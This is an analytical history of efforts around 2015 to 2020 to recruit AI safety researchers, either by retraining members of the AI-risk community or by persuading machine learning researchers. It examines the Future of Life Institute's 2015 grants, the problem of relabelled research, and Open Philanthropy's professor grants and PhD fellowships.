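# Recruiting for AI safety in the late 2010s: retraining people worried about AI risk or persuading machine learning researchers

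## The shortage of safety researchers and the two groups who could fill it

Technical AI safety is research meant to make AI systems behave as intended and not cause serious harm. Very few people did this work in the second half of the 2010s. Unusually for a young field, the organisations that wanted more of it had money and open posts but could not find enough qualified people.

Recruiters could look for safety researchers in two groups. Members of the AI-risk community already took catastrophic risk from AI seriously. Most of them came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money, or from the web forum LessWrong. Few had any training in machine learning (ML), the branch of AI in which programs learn from data. Established ML researchers had the training and had published papers or held research posts, but most of them worked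 on other problems. Between about 2015 and 2020, recruiters tried to teach ML to the first group and to persuade the second to take AI risk seriously.

### What the work was, and why it came to need machine learning

In 2018, the field was small enough that *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) could cover its technical core in about ten pages. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that equals or exceeds human intelligence across a wide variety of cognitive tasks. The review covers both the problems such a system might pose and ideas for designing a safe one.

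Much of this research concerned alignment, the part of safety that deals with what a system aims at. Dewey (2017), in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, identified two priorities, reward learning and reliability. An AI system can easily pursue a goal that someone can measure, such as a bank balance, but most of what people care about can't be measured that way. In reward learning, the system therefore has to learn the goal from people and act cautiously while it is unsure. Reliability means behaving sensibly in situations outside the narrow set the system trained on. Dewey's example was a picture of a panda altered so that an image classifier, a program that labels pictures, mislabeled it in a way no human would.

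Deep learning changed who could work on such questions. Programmers once wrote the rules an AI program followed. In deep learning, they instead set up a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, and an algorithm changes the numbers until the network does well on examples or earns a high score. In *Positively shaping the development of artificial intelligence* (2017), Robert Wiblin of the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours used the Go program AlphaGo to show how far deep learning had advanced. AlphaGo beat a professional in October 2015 and one of the world's best players five months later. Some experts had expected this to take another decade.

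Before then, a good mathematician could join the field with few other qualifications. Two institutes did almost all the work in 2014, according to AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), a guest post by Seb Farquhar. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford mostly studied broad strategic questions, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) pursued a technical agenda that had little to do with deep learning.

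Three years later the result that most excited Dewey came from a joint project of the AI labs OpenAI and DeepMind. An AI system performed a series of behaviours, a person rated them, and the ratings guided what the system learned next. The method is easy to understand, but getting the next result required a researcher who could train such a system, notice when training had gone wrong and find out why.

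MIRI moved part of the way in the same direction. Future of Life Institute's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, the written version of a talk about a new MIRI agenda, lists problems such as actions that are hard to evaluate and edge cases that satisfy a goal as stated. According to *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (Leech, 2020), about half of MIRI's research from 2016 on belonged to its ML agenda. People who knew no ML could still be useful for the other half, which is one reason recruiters could disagree about whom to look for.

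### Who was recruiting

MIRI, a non-profit in Berkeley, had worried about machine intelligence since the early 2000s. At the end of 2016 it had seven research fellows and a budget of $1.75 million, which made it the largest technical safety group in the world by Farquhar's count.

Google's DeepMind was probably the largest and most advanced group trying to build general machine intelligence. It employed the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers, most of whom had joined in the last weeks of the year. OpenAI, a non-profit lab that began in 2015 with $1 billion in pledges, probably had the equivalent of 0.5 to 1.5. Farquhar based the lab figures on hearsay about hiring, so they may be off by a person or two, which is a large error for teams this small.

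The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, opened in 2016 under Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. As a university centre, it could supervise doctoral students in computer science, which MIRI and the labs could not do. Open Philanthropy provided $5.5 million to launch it, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016).

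Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It took up AI safety in 2015, when few other philanthropists were interested. Berger and Oehlsen recall in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that, because so much was unknown, it chose to fund academic research, new institutions and the training of people.

Dewey, who ran its grants on AI risk, called this field-building, meaning spending to increase the number and quality of people in a research field rather than to buy particular results. Part of the appeal was practical, because a funder who wants to affect the long-run future of civilisation cannot test repeatedly what works but can count the people in a field from year to year.

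The foundation's grants in 2017 included $30 million to OpenAI and $3.75 million to MIRI, according to the *Timeline of AI safety*. It had been much warier of MIRI the year before, when it gave $500,000 despite strong reservations about the research agenda and said it found the quality of the work hard to judge. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute general support 2017* (2017), the foundation changed its mind partly because of a very positive review of MIRI's paper on logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved. The reviewer was an ML researcher, so the main funder wanted an opinion from the established profession even on a mathematical paper from the least ML-minded group in the field.

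### How few people there were

Wiblin estimated in 2017 that fewer than 100 people in the world were working directly on making AI safe. He estimated that global spending on this work was $9 million that year, up from $3 million in 2015, and that others spent more than 100 times as much on making AI more powerful. He described "a surplus of funding and a shortage of researchers", the imbalance that drove the recruiting. One exception he named was MIRI, which could still use donations because it could not get ordinary academic grants.

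Farquhar's totals, in the copy that AI Impacts carries, are $1.75 million for 2014, $3.28 million for 2015 and $6.56 million for 2016. For 2017, that copy gives a forecast of $10.5 million, described as a very loose guess, while Leech quotes Farquhar's grand total as $9.09 million, the figure that later writers repeat. This difference matters far less than Farquhar's choice of what to count.

Farquhar included only organisations working explicitly to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines. That left out everyone who studied verification, auditing or transparency for other reasons, and Leech later argued that such academic work contributed at least as much as the explicit safety groups did, to within an order of magnitude. Farquhar also tried to count money when researchers spent it rather than when a donor announced it, which helps explain how one grant to OpenAI could be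 three times the whole field's estimated budget for the year.

But his totals also covered strategy, outreach and even rationality training, so the technical share was smaller than the headline figure. He estimated that a researcher at an industrial lab cost roughly $300,000 a year, including overheads and computing. By his estimate, someone who left a lightly funded non-profit for OpenAI then cost about ten times as much, although the field had not gained a researcher. Several key researchers made such moves in 2016. The doubling of spending that year is therefore poor evidence that the number of researchers doubled.

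By September 2025, technical AI safety had roughly 600 full-time equivalents, with another 500 or so in governance, policy and advocacy. These numbers also come from adding up staff at organisations that describe their work as AI safety, so they exclude people in university groups who do similar research under another name. The field had grown about tenfold in eight years, but Berger and Oehlsen still describe a severe talent bottleneck.

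### The two pools

The best available numbers on the size of the AI-risk community come from Leech, who in 2020 counted 94 people who had posted on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion, since late 2018. Of these, 37 worked on the subject full time. An online group that 80,000 Hours ran for people interested in AI safety had 400 members, almost all junior. Surely many more people had read the arguments and believed them, but 400 is a fair guess at how many had actively expressed interest.

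There are no statistics on their skills, only examples. Wiblin held up Paul Christiano as a model. Christiano was an outstanding mathematics student who moved to Berkeley to learn about AI safety, did research in learning theory and wrote about safety independently until OpenAI offered him a job. Another of Wiblin's examples, Niel Bowerman, studied physics and went into managing research. Quantitative degrees were common in this group but senior researchers were rare, and Leech thought the field's main bottleneck was people able to guide and train juniors. Wiblin's advice on who should try technical research suited this group well. He asked whether a person could complete a PhD at a top-20 programme in computer science or a similar subject, and added that they did not need to have one.

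The ML pool was orders of magnitude larger. Leech roughly estimates that 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists work on AI. Fewer of them were potential recruits, since the safety groups wanted people who could publish at the leading conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) is an unusually good source on what such people thought. Its survey went to 1,634 researchers who had published at the 2015 meetings of NIPS and ICML, two of the main ML conferences, and 352 of them (21%) answered in May and June 2016.

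Recruiters liked to quote the finding that 48% of respondents wanted society to give research on minimising the risks of AI a higher priority, while 12% wanted a lower one. A more telling set of questions followed an excerpt from Russell's argument that a very capable system with slightly wrong goals could do enormous damage. Seventy per cent of respondents agreed that he had identified at least a moderately important problem, but only 5% placed it among the most important in the field. When asked how valuable it would be to work on this problem now, compared with other problems in the field, 63% chose "less valuable" or "much less valuable", and about 8% chose one of the two answers rating it more valuable.

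So the typical ML researcher of 2016 thought that somebody should look into AI safety later, but that other work was more useful for now. That made researchers much harder to recruit than you would expect from the 48% figure.

The survey is least informative about senior researchers, which matters for recruiting because they have students and laboratories of their own. When Grace and colleagues compared respondents with a random group of non-respondents, the respondents averaged 8.6 years in the field and about 2,700 citations, compared with 11.1 years and about 4,500 citations for the non-respondents. Grace and colleagues called the differences small, but these gaps are too wide to attribute to chance.

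AI Impacts, a forecasting project led by Katja Grace, has repeated the survey three times. Its report on the latest round, from 2024, is *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which summarizes the results as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) covers the round before that, which had 2,778 respondents. Their combined forecast gave an even chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, compared with 2061 in the 2016 survey.

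Opinion about the danger moved much less. The median respondent in 2016 gave a 5% chance to an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, and AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) reports the same figure. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the 2023 survey's method gives a median of 5% on most versions of the question and 10% on one. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) describes a newer survey, apparently from outside this series, in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. Researchers who want the field to slow down may not be willing to change their own research topics, and none of these figures measures that willingness.

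### Two routes and the people who fit both

The retraining route means teaching ML to members of the AI-risk community, and the conversion route means persuading or funding ML researchers to work on safety. Recruiters already trust the motives of the people they retrain but are unsure of their competence, whereas they trust the competence of ML researchers but are unsure of their motives.

Many recruits do not fit neatly into either group. A student might read about AI risk at nineteen, choose a doctorate in ML partly because of it, and join a safety team at twenty-six. A retraining programme that paid for a summer of the student's study could count this as a success, and so could a fellowship for ML doctoral students. Christiano's path was roughly like this, since he was worried about AI risk first and built his research record afterwards.

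Dewey had high hopes for doctoral students, whether or not they were worried about AI risk. They already had many of the necessary skills and were early enough in their careers to explore. He thought that paying them to start on safety was among the best ways to have experts ready even if advanced AI came soon.

### The arithmetic of recruitment

A simple product helps in comparing the attempts that recruiters made:

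recruits = people reached × share willing × share able × share whose work proves useful

Each share is a fraction of the people who passed the previous stage. "Able" means able to do research at the required level after any training the programme provides. "Useful" is the hardest to measure because it depends on what turns out to matter for safety. Since the terms multiply, a very low value for any one of them keeps the result low even if the others are high.

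People who favour retraining think few researchers will ever care enough to change direction, while a clever and motivated person can learn machine learning in a year or two. They would therefore start with people who are already willing and train them. People who favour persuading machine learning researchers think skill is harder to find than concern. In their view, research skill takes many years to build and most people never acquire it, whereas a few good conversations or a grant might be enough to interest a researcher in AI risk. Dewey leaned towards this second view on alignment. He argued that the academic field already contained people with the right skills, and reported that finding common ground with them had been easier than expected.

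By a rough estimate, the two groups could have supplied similar numbers of safety researchers. Suppose a recruiter reached all 1,634 authors on the 2016 survey's list, and only the roughly 8% who rated work on Russell's problem above other work in the field were willing to do safety research. That would give about 137 people, nearly all of them able to do it, which is more than the whole field employed in 2017. To get as many from the 400 members of the 80,000 Hours group, a training programme would have to bring about a third of them up to research standard, assuming all were willing.

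Both parts of this sum are generous. Ticking a box on a survey is much easier than abandoning a successful line of research, and not every member of an online group would give up a job to study.

The last factor, usefulness, can change which group comes out ahead. A researcher who takes safety money may describe work already under way as safety research, a practice known as relabelling. If half the converts did this, the training programme would need to succeed with only about 17% of its 400 people to match them. Retrained recruits may also produce nothing useful, even if they work hard on the right question.

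The product also leaves out what recruits do later. A professor who takes up safety can supervise students for decades, and Dewey described the field as having a chicken-and-egg problem, since students need professors to host them and professors need interested students. One senior convert might therefore be worth several junior ones, if the professor actually changes direction.

It also leaves out the counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what a programme's participants did and what they would have done without it. This matters most for the middle group. They are both willing and able, so any programme that enrols them will show excellent results, but they are also the people most likely to have gone into safety without help. If a programme enrols forty of them and changes the plans of only five, it has added five researchers to the field.

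## The 2015 Future of Life Institute grants to AI researchers

The first large attempt to persuade machine learning researchers to work on AI safety was a 2015 grant competition run by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a small Boston-area non-profit that relied mostly on volunteers. FLI invited researchers worldwide to propose work on keeping AI safe and beneficial. About 300 applied and 37 won grants. FLI planned to pay them roughly $7 million over three years, about twice what Farquhar thinks the whole field spent in 2015.

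### The Puerto Rico meeting and the open letter

FLI started with leaders in AI, gathering 79 people in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015 to discuss where the technology was heading. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists the three founders of DeepMind, Google's research director Peter Norvig and Stuart Russell as members of the organising committee. Speakers covered jobs, law, how soon human-level AI might arrive and whether AI could set off an "intelligence explosion" by improving itself faster and faster. The organisers excluded journalists and banned repeating a talk without the speaker's permission. On both full days they left more than two hours after lunch for conversation on the beach.

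In *2015*, FLI's review of its year, Conn (2015) writes that few AI researchers had been thinking about safety before the meeting, but that almost everyone there had signed an open letter by the end. The letter called for research to make AI more robust and beneficial, and eventually drew more than 8,600 signatures.

The near-unanimity in Puerto Rico is less impressive than it sounds, because some of the guests, such as Nick Bostrom of Oxford and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, had written about AI risk for years, and the others could sign the 2015 letter without changing their work. Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who led the Future of Life Institute, later admitted in its *2017 Annual Report* (2018) that the letter "merely spoke in vague terms" about keeping AI beneficial. He contrasted it with the principles from a second meeting, at Asilomar in 2017, which mention superintelligence and existential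 risk by name.

### From a donation to 37 projects

The letter did bring in money from Elon Musk, who had attended the meeting. FLI says that seeing so many leading researchers agree about safety moved him to fund research on it. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge announced his $10 million donation on 15 January (CSER 2015). FLI set aside $6 million of it for a first competition and published the call for proposals a week later.

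The Future of Life Institute (FLI) wanted researchers to enter areas that were new to them, so its *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) told applicants that "prior relevant publications are not required". Work meant to make AI more capable was ineligible. FLI gave priority to problems that would still matter if AI far surpassed its 2015 abilities, but a near-term problem could qualify if solving it looked like a first step towards something longer-term. FLI wanted to fund research that ordinary funders would reject, and it warned that projects suited to its program would generally be poor candidates for government science grants.

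Applicants had under six weeks to send a summary of 300 to 500 words, a rough budget and a CV. A panel screened these and invited the best applicants to write a full proposal of up to 15 pages by 17 May. Outside experts reviewed the proposals, and the panel ranked them and adjusted budgets. The Future of Life Institute announced the winners on 1 July. According to its *Grants Timeline* (2015), the money went out on 1 September and the longest grants ran until August 2018.

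Open Philanthropy was considering adding money to the grants, so Howie Lempel, who ran its work on global catastrophic risks, read the first-round applications with Dario Amodei, a technical adviser who later co-wrote the research agenda *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. In *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), Open Philanthropy praised the proposals' overall quality but said there were significantly fewer very strong ones than FLI's poll of its reviewers had implied. It still expected good projects to go unfunded, and contributed $1,186,000.

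Amodei also joined the review panel. He argued for 11 proposals that Open Philanthropy thought would otherwise have failed in the first round. Ten of them advanced and four won grants, so his support may have decided more than a tenth of the final awards.

Small budgets were a serious problem for the competition. FLI told finalists that proposals under $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and five of the 32 grants for individual research projects were between $98,400 and $100,813. A fifteen-page proposal is a lot of work for a grant of that size, especially for a professor at a leading university who can apply to other funders. Some strong applicants from leading universities withdrew between the rounds. Open Philanthropy did not learn their reasons, but it suspected that the small budgets had contributed and that this was partly why deep learning was under-represented among the winners.

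Only two of the project summaries describe work mainly on deep learning: Fuxin Li's study at Georgia Tech of when a deep network is about to make a mistake, and Kaj Sotala's $20,000 project on whether such networks could learn human moral concepts. The competition therefore reached few of the deep learning researchers that safety groups needed.

### Who received the money

The grants listed in the Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) add up to about $6.7 million. FLI's own totals range from $7.1 million in that report to $6.5 million on its current page about the programme.

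A good part of this money went to people who were already worried about AI risk. The largest grant was $1.5 million to Bostrom for a joint centre on AI policy. Oxford University's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) names his Future of Humanity Institute and CSER as the beneficiaries, both of which already worked on long-term AI risk. The Bostrom grant, two grants to MIRI and one to the Centre for Effective Altruism made up 29% of the money.

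Most of the other winners were established academics, and their proposals tended to start from what they already did. The summaries in the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* make this fairly easy to see:

- André Platzer of Carnegie Mellon had built KeYmaera, a tool for proving that a computer-controlled physical system stays safe, and had used it on a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. He won $200,000 to extend the tool to systems that contain AI.
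- Manuela Veloso, also at Carnegie Mellon, worked on mobile service robots. She won $200,000 to make robots explain their decisions.
- Francesca Rossi of Padua worked on formal methods for reasoning about preferences and constraints. She won $275,000 to use them to build ethical principles into group decisions by people and machines.
- Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State, a machine learning researcher and president of the main American AI society, won $200,000 to study how a system could notice that it was in a situation its designers had not anticipated. He described this as a break from traditional research.
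- Russell won $342,727, the largest award for a single research project, to study how machines could learn what people value.

At least 13 of the 37 grant leaders, including Dietterich, Rossi and Russell, appear in the group photograph from Puerto Rico. Platzer and Veloso do not, so the competition did reach people outside that group. But some of the researchers it seemed to have won over were already interested before the grants were offered.

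### What Open Philanthropy concluded in 2017

The best assessment of the grants is Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute*, which appeared about a year and a half into the projects. It relies heavily on the opinion of Dewey, who was judging a competition he had helped FLI run before he joined Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy mostly avoided naming projects, to protect their leaders' reputations, so outsiders cannot check which ones he meant.

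| How Open Philanthropy described the projects | Number | Would similar work have happened anyway? |
|---|---|---|
| Particularly likely to help the field grow | 4 | No opinion |
| Promising enough that it might have funded them itself | 9 | Unlikely |
| Policy and strategy | 6 | Somewhat likely, for at least some |
| Led by people or organisations in effective altruism | 8 | Somewhat likely |
| Rationality training and a summer school for gifted students | 2 | No opinion |

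These numbers add up to 29, so at least eight projects are missing. More are missing if Open Philanthropy counted any project twice, which it could easily have done because it grouped some projects by promise, others by subject and others by who led them. Bostrom's policy centre, for example, would fit under both policy and effective altruism. Open Philanthropy does not explain the gap. Perhaps the missing projects were academic work that seemed neither especially promising nor likely to have happened anyway.

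On a generous count, 13 of the 37 projects (35%) were promising new work by outsiders. That includes the nine promising projects and the four that seemed good for the field. It assumes that outsiders led all four and would not have done the work without FLI's money, neither of which Open Philanthropy claims. On a strict count, only the nine that Open Philanthropy called both promising and unlikely to have happened otherwise qualify, or 24%. Even that figure assumes that none of the nine belonged to effective altruists.

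The share of promising new projects is higher when judging only how well FLI chose among outsiders. Excluding the eight effective altruist grants, the rationality training and the summer school leaves 27 grants, assuming no overlap, and raises the range to 33% to 48%. The results look worse per dollar. If the whole $6.7 million is divided by the number of promising new projects, each cost about $516,000 on the generous reading and $745,000 on the strict one, several times the typical project grant of $130,000.

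These results are all imprecise. Dewey had "relatively low confidence" in his judgements of the four and the nine because nobody at Open Philanthropy had evaluated the projects in depth. If he misjudged only three projects, the strict share could be as low as 16% or as high as 32%.

The review's output figures, 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops, are actual counts from FLI, but the details in its *2016 Annual Report* (2017) make them less impressive. The list of papers includes a MIRI working paper and an Oxford technical report, neither of which is peer-reviewed in the usual sense. At least eight entries came through the grants to MIRI and Bostrom, so they aren't evidence that anyone changed fields. The 87 workshops include every one that a recipient took part in, but the grants paid for only 15.

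Open Philanthropy was surprised by how cheap the projects were. Many ran for three years on an average of about $60,000 a year, less than it expected a single graduate student to cost. A professor can hardly redirect a laboratory with so little money. Other funders were presumably paying for most of the laboratory's time, and they had their own expectations about what it would produce.

The foundation also tried to work out what its contribution had achieved. About eight of the 37 projects had been below the cut-off before the foundation offered money, although FLI might have funded some of them anyway by shrinking other grants. Judging by their first-year reports, six had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. Lempel thought the results were worth the money but was less sure they were worth the considerable time he had spent.

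### Relabelling

Open Philanthropy's main worry about the research itself was relabelling, which concerned it somewhat more than it had when it made the grant. It did not accuse any particular project of relabelling or estimate how common it was.

Researchers can honestly relabel their existing work as safety research. A professor who studies probabilistic inference (calculating how likely things are given incomplete evidence) could truthfully answer a call for research on robust AI without changing any plans, because more reliable inference would make AI systems more robust. FLI's call may have encouraged such relabelling by accepting near-term problems and asking finalists how the project fitted into their present research.

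An outsider would struggle to tell from FLI's list of papers whether a grant changed a researcher's plans. Stefano Ermon of Stanford, for example, won $250,000 for inference methods with guarantees of accuracy, and one listed paper from his grant concerns the Fourier analysis of hash functions, a mathematical tool for such methods. FLI says in its note on the paper that the approach lends itself to formal guarantees and verification. That description is fair and matches what Ermon had promised, but it would be just as fair if he had planned the paper long before he heard of FLI.

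Platzer and a co-author presented a paper at a conference on 18 and 19 January 2016, 20 weeks after the first grant money went out. FLI credits the paper to his grant, but conferences usually need months to review and publish a paper, so much of the work was probably under way before the grant began. That makes the paper poor evidence that the grant changed what he did. His application did say openly that he would extend an existing tool, and most scientists who change direction bring their old tools with them.

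Russell's grant produced both new and familiar work. He had proposed a cooperative version of inverse reinforcement learning, a method in which a machine infers what someone wants by watching what they do. In his version, the person and the machine share a goal that only the person knows, so the person has a reason to teach and the machine has a reason to learn. Russell and his colleagues published it at NIPS in 2016. FLI also credits the grant with a paper on making tree search more efficient so that artificial agents can look further ahead. That sounds much like making AI more capable, which the call had ruled out. If one grant can produce both kinds of work, it is too crude to classify whole projects as either genuine safety research or relabelled AI research.

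Grant reports can't settle the matter because they compare results with the proposal. To detect relabelling, a funder needs to know what the researcher would have done without the money. FLI was well placed to find out, since it had turned down more than 250 applicants, some of them narrowly. It could have followed those just above and just below the cut-off for five years and compared how much they published on safety, but nobody seems to have done this.

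Relabelling matters less if, as Leech believes, ordinary academic work contributes a great deal to safety. Ermon's hash functions may then be useful whatever his motives were. But if he would have studied them anyway, FLI's money added to the field only by freeing other funds for him to spend.

### Effects beyond the 37 projects

Open Philanthropy believed that, apart from any results of the funded projects, the competition had made safety research look more legitimate and had prompted researchers in neighbouring fields to consider what they might contribute. It was unsure how large these effects were, and thought its own money had added little to them because FLI would have held the competition anyway.

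The most concrete example is Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild, a workshop that Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford organised at ICML 2016 with support from the grants. It put safety on the programme of a conference that machine learning researchers already attended. Open Philanthropy thought the workshop had helped to build the field, but Steinhardt was one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, and the organisation gave no figures for attendance or for what participants did afterwards.

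Open Philanthropy also pointed to the National Science Foundation (NSF), a major government funder of American computer science. In August 2015, NSF's *Dear Colleague Letter* (2015) invited proposals on systems that monitor themselves and recognise their own limits, to "ensure that intelligent systems behave as intended". Russell had argued for including such language. An NSF official had contacted him partly because of the open letter, but Open Philanthropy did not know whether the grants had played any part.

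If the letter from Puerto Rico did influence a public funder, that could matter more than any single FLI grant, because the NSF supports far more researchers than FLI could. But the NSF said that this was not a new programme and that proposals would compete for the existing budget. The invitation may have encouraged some people to apply and others to reword descriptions of work they were already doing. The NSF did set up a dedicated programme in 2023. *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* describes it as a response to the growing size and abilities of AI systems and their use in high-stakes settings. By then, there were many more obvious reasons for such a programme than a letter from 2015.

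Open Philanthropy also thought that a programme on explainable AI at DARPA, the American military's research agency, might be connected with the publicity around the competition, but it had no specific evidence for this.

### Who stayed with safety

Nobody has published a systematic account of what the 37 recipients did next, so only a few can be traced. Ermon was still involved in January 2017, when he joined a panel on the technical research agenda at the Future of Life Institute's Asilomar meeting. Russell later led CHAI, but he had already helped to organise the Puerto Rico meeting, so he can hardly be counted as someone the grants won over.

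Percy Liang of Stanford is the best candidate for a lasting recruit to AI safety. He won $255,160 from FLI in 2015 to study how machine learning systems could detect their own failures. In May 2017 he received $1,337,600 over four years for research on safety and alignment with three graduate students, according to Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang*. He later received another $1.5 million over three years, bringing the total of the two later grants to about 11 times the FLI grant.

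FLI may not deserve all the credit for Liang's interest. He published a paper from his FLI grant with Steinhardt, who had attended the Puerto Rico conference and already cared about AI risk, and who may have influenced him as much as the money did. The later grants also make it hard to tell how long his interest would have lasted without funding. But those grants supported students too, and Open Philanthropy hoped the last one would "help to build a pipeline for younger researchers to work on AI alignment". By then it was also paying doctoral students directly through its own fellowships.

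## Open Philanthropy's fellowships for machine learning PhD students

Open Philanthropy had only added money to FLI's competition. When it made its own grants for technical safety research, it started with a few professors and then, from 2018, paid students directly. Dewey explained the strategy in his 2017 talk by comparing two futures. In one, AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did arrives by surprise, and few people have spent their careers on its risks. In the other, people who have spent their careers on those risks have worked alongside each other and criticised each other's ideas for years. He thought a good outcome was much more likely in the second.

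He thought the chance of such AI within about 20 years, by 2036, was more than 10%, and he favoured grants that would still be useful if it came that soon. If it came in 2036, someone who began a five-year doctorate in 2018 would have about 13 years after finishing it to do research.

### Grants to professors

The largest academic grant was $5.5 million over five years for Stuart Russell's centre, CHAI. In *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016), Open Philanthropy wrote that it hoped a well-funded centre at a major university would make it easier for researchers to learn about safety and consider a career in it. It also forecast a 50% chance that, two years on, CHAI would both be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation in the view of at least one of the foundation's technical advisers.

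In July 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) announced $2.4 million over four years for the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms, where Yoshua Bengio ran one of the best deep learning groups in the world. Two-thirds of the money was for Bengio and his colleagues at the Université de Montréal, and the rest for two professors at McGill. Many of the most talented young researchers spent time in Bengio's lab before moving to other universities or companies, so the foundation expected the grant to reach people well beyond Montreal. It let Bengio choose his projects but said it would probably not renew the grant if he spent half or more of the money on directions it did not find promising.

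Percy Liang's grant at Stanford, which began the same month, came with a similar condition. Open Philanthropy said it would decide whether to renew the grant partly by how well his group had brought students into the field. Liang planned to spend about 20% of his research time on the work. Open Philanthropy had already paid him $25,000 to spend time discussing what he might do.

All this took a lot of staff time. Dewey described the approach as personal and hands-on, because the foundation's interests were "a little bit unusual" and hard to communicate. Long conversations may also have reduced the risk of relabelling, which had become a greater worry after the FLI grants, but they could not eliminate it. Dewey was pleased with a workshop where academics approached problems close to their existing fields from an angle nearer to alignment, though a sceptic could say they had only learned which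 terms to use.

Until then, the foundation had supported students mainly through their professors, who decided how to spend the money. Dewey said that a fellowship paid directly to students would be experimental at first.

### How the AI Fellowship worked

Full-time doctoral students in AI or machine learning could apply from any country and in any year of their degree, as could undergraduates about to start a doctorate. Each fellow received $40,000 a year to live on, $10,000 a year for research expenses, and tuition and fees, through the fifth year of the doctorate. According to Open Philanthropy's *AI Fellowship*, fellows could take the money to a different research group or university, or postpone it during an internship. The foundation would also try to help fellows who wanted to continue outside academia.

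A student who has their own stipend depends less on a supervisor's grants and so has more say over what to study. That independence may have mattered more to the winners than the money. The foundation welcomed applicants who already had funding, and several winners had other options. Chris Maddison, in the first class, was already a research scientist at DeepMind and had been a founding member of the AlphaGo project. Clare Lyle, in the third, was a Rhodes Scholar.

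Applicants sent a two-page research statement, a CV and up to three letters of recommendation. The foundation chose fellows for academic excellence, technical knowledge, careful reasoning and an interest in making AI's long-term, large-scale effects central to their research. It wanted to hold gatherings once or twice a year where fellows could get to know each other and argue about which research was worth doing, but it did not tell them what to work on. UCSB GradPost's *The Open Phil AI Fellowship now accepting applications* (2020) reprinted the October 2020 call, which was open to students interested in "any research topic within AI".

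The foundation later asked more specifically for fellows interested in research that makes a global catastrophe from advanced AI less likely, according to a version of its programme page from 2021 or later. Applicants could meet this standard by planning research that the foundation thought directly valuable, or by reasoning carefully about how another topic related to the risk. The foundation thought a student's reasoning could be more informative than their immediate plans, which fellows could change.

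### Five classes

Dewey ran the first two classes, which Open Philanthropy announced in *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2018) and *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2019). Three more classes followed. The acceptance rates and costs per fellow below come from dividing the published figures.

| Class | Fellows | Applicants | Acceptance rate | Estimated cost | Cost per fellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7 | over 180 | under 3.9% | $1,245,000 | $178,000 |
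| 2019 | 8 | over 175 | under 4.6% | $2,325,000 | $291,000 |
| 2020 | 10 | over 380 | under 2.7% | $2,300,000 | $230,000 |
| 2021 | 4 (or 5) | 397 | 1.0% (or 1.3%) | $1,000,000 (or $1,300,000) | $250,000 (or $260,000) |
| 2022 | 11 | not published | unknown | $1,840,000 | $167,000 |

For 2021, Open Philanthropy counts four fellows in its announcement but names five. Good Ventures, the foundation of Tuna and Moskovitz, counts five and gives a higher cost. Perhaps a fifth student joined late and nobody corrected the first announcement.

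The figures for 2018 also differ, though by less. Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2018) lists $1,135,000 for that class, $110,000 less than Open Philanthropy's figure. The University of Oxford's *DPhil student Ruth Fong selected as AI Fellow* also reports about $1.1 million, so the larger number is probably a later revision. Open Philanthropy warned that tuition and exchange rates could change its estimates.

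If the 2021 class had five members, the programme chose 41 students and cost Open Philanthropy about $9 million, less than a third of its 2017 grant to OpenAI. The cost per fellow depended a lot on how many years of the doctorate remained. A student who won before starting a five-year doctorate would receive $250,000 plus tuition, compared with $100,000 plus tuition for one with two years left.

The figure for 2022 is low because Open Philanthropy split the cost of five of the eleven fellows equally with FLI, which by then had its own fellowship. If all eleven cost about the same, the full cost of each was roughly $216,000.

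Open Philanthropy accepted fewer than 3% of the more than 1,130 applications it received in the fellowship's first four rounds, whereas FLI had funded about 12% of its applicants in 2015. Applications more than doubled between 2019 and 2020, but the 2021 class was the smallest of all.

Open Philanthropy had plenty of money and a shortage of researchers, so it is odd that it turned away so many people. Thirty fellows would have cost about $7.8 million at the 2021 price, which the foundation could surely have afforded. Perhaps few applicants were good enough, or few convinced the application readers that they cared about AI's long-term effects. The foundation had also wanted a small group from the start, so the acceptance rate alone does not show how many suitable students it rejected.

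### What the fellows worked on

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded and led Open Philanthropy, described the fellowship's aim at an event in December 2017, just after the first deadline. According to the transcript, GiveWell's *SF research event 2017-12-4 Open Phil half* (2018), he wanted junior researchers to be able to build their careers around AI safety and "not just around AI capabilities".

In an online discussion about whether to fund more safety students, a foundation staff member who signed as Catherine said that the fellows were "mostly not early-career 'AI safety' researchers". She was evidently Catherine Olsson, who shared responsibility for the 2020 class with Dewey. The person she was answering replied that the reason for funding the fellows must then be quite different from the reason for funding safety researchers.

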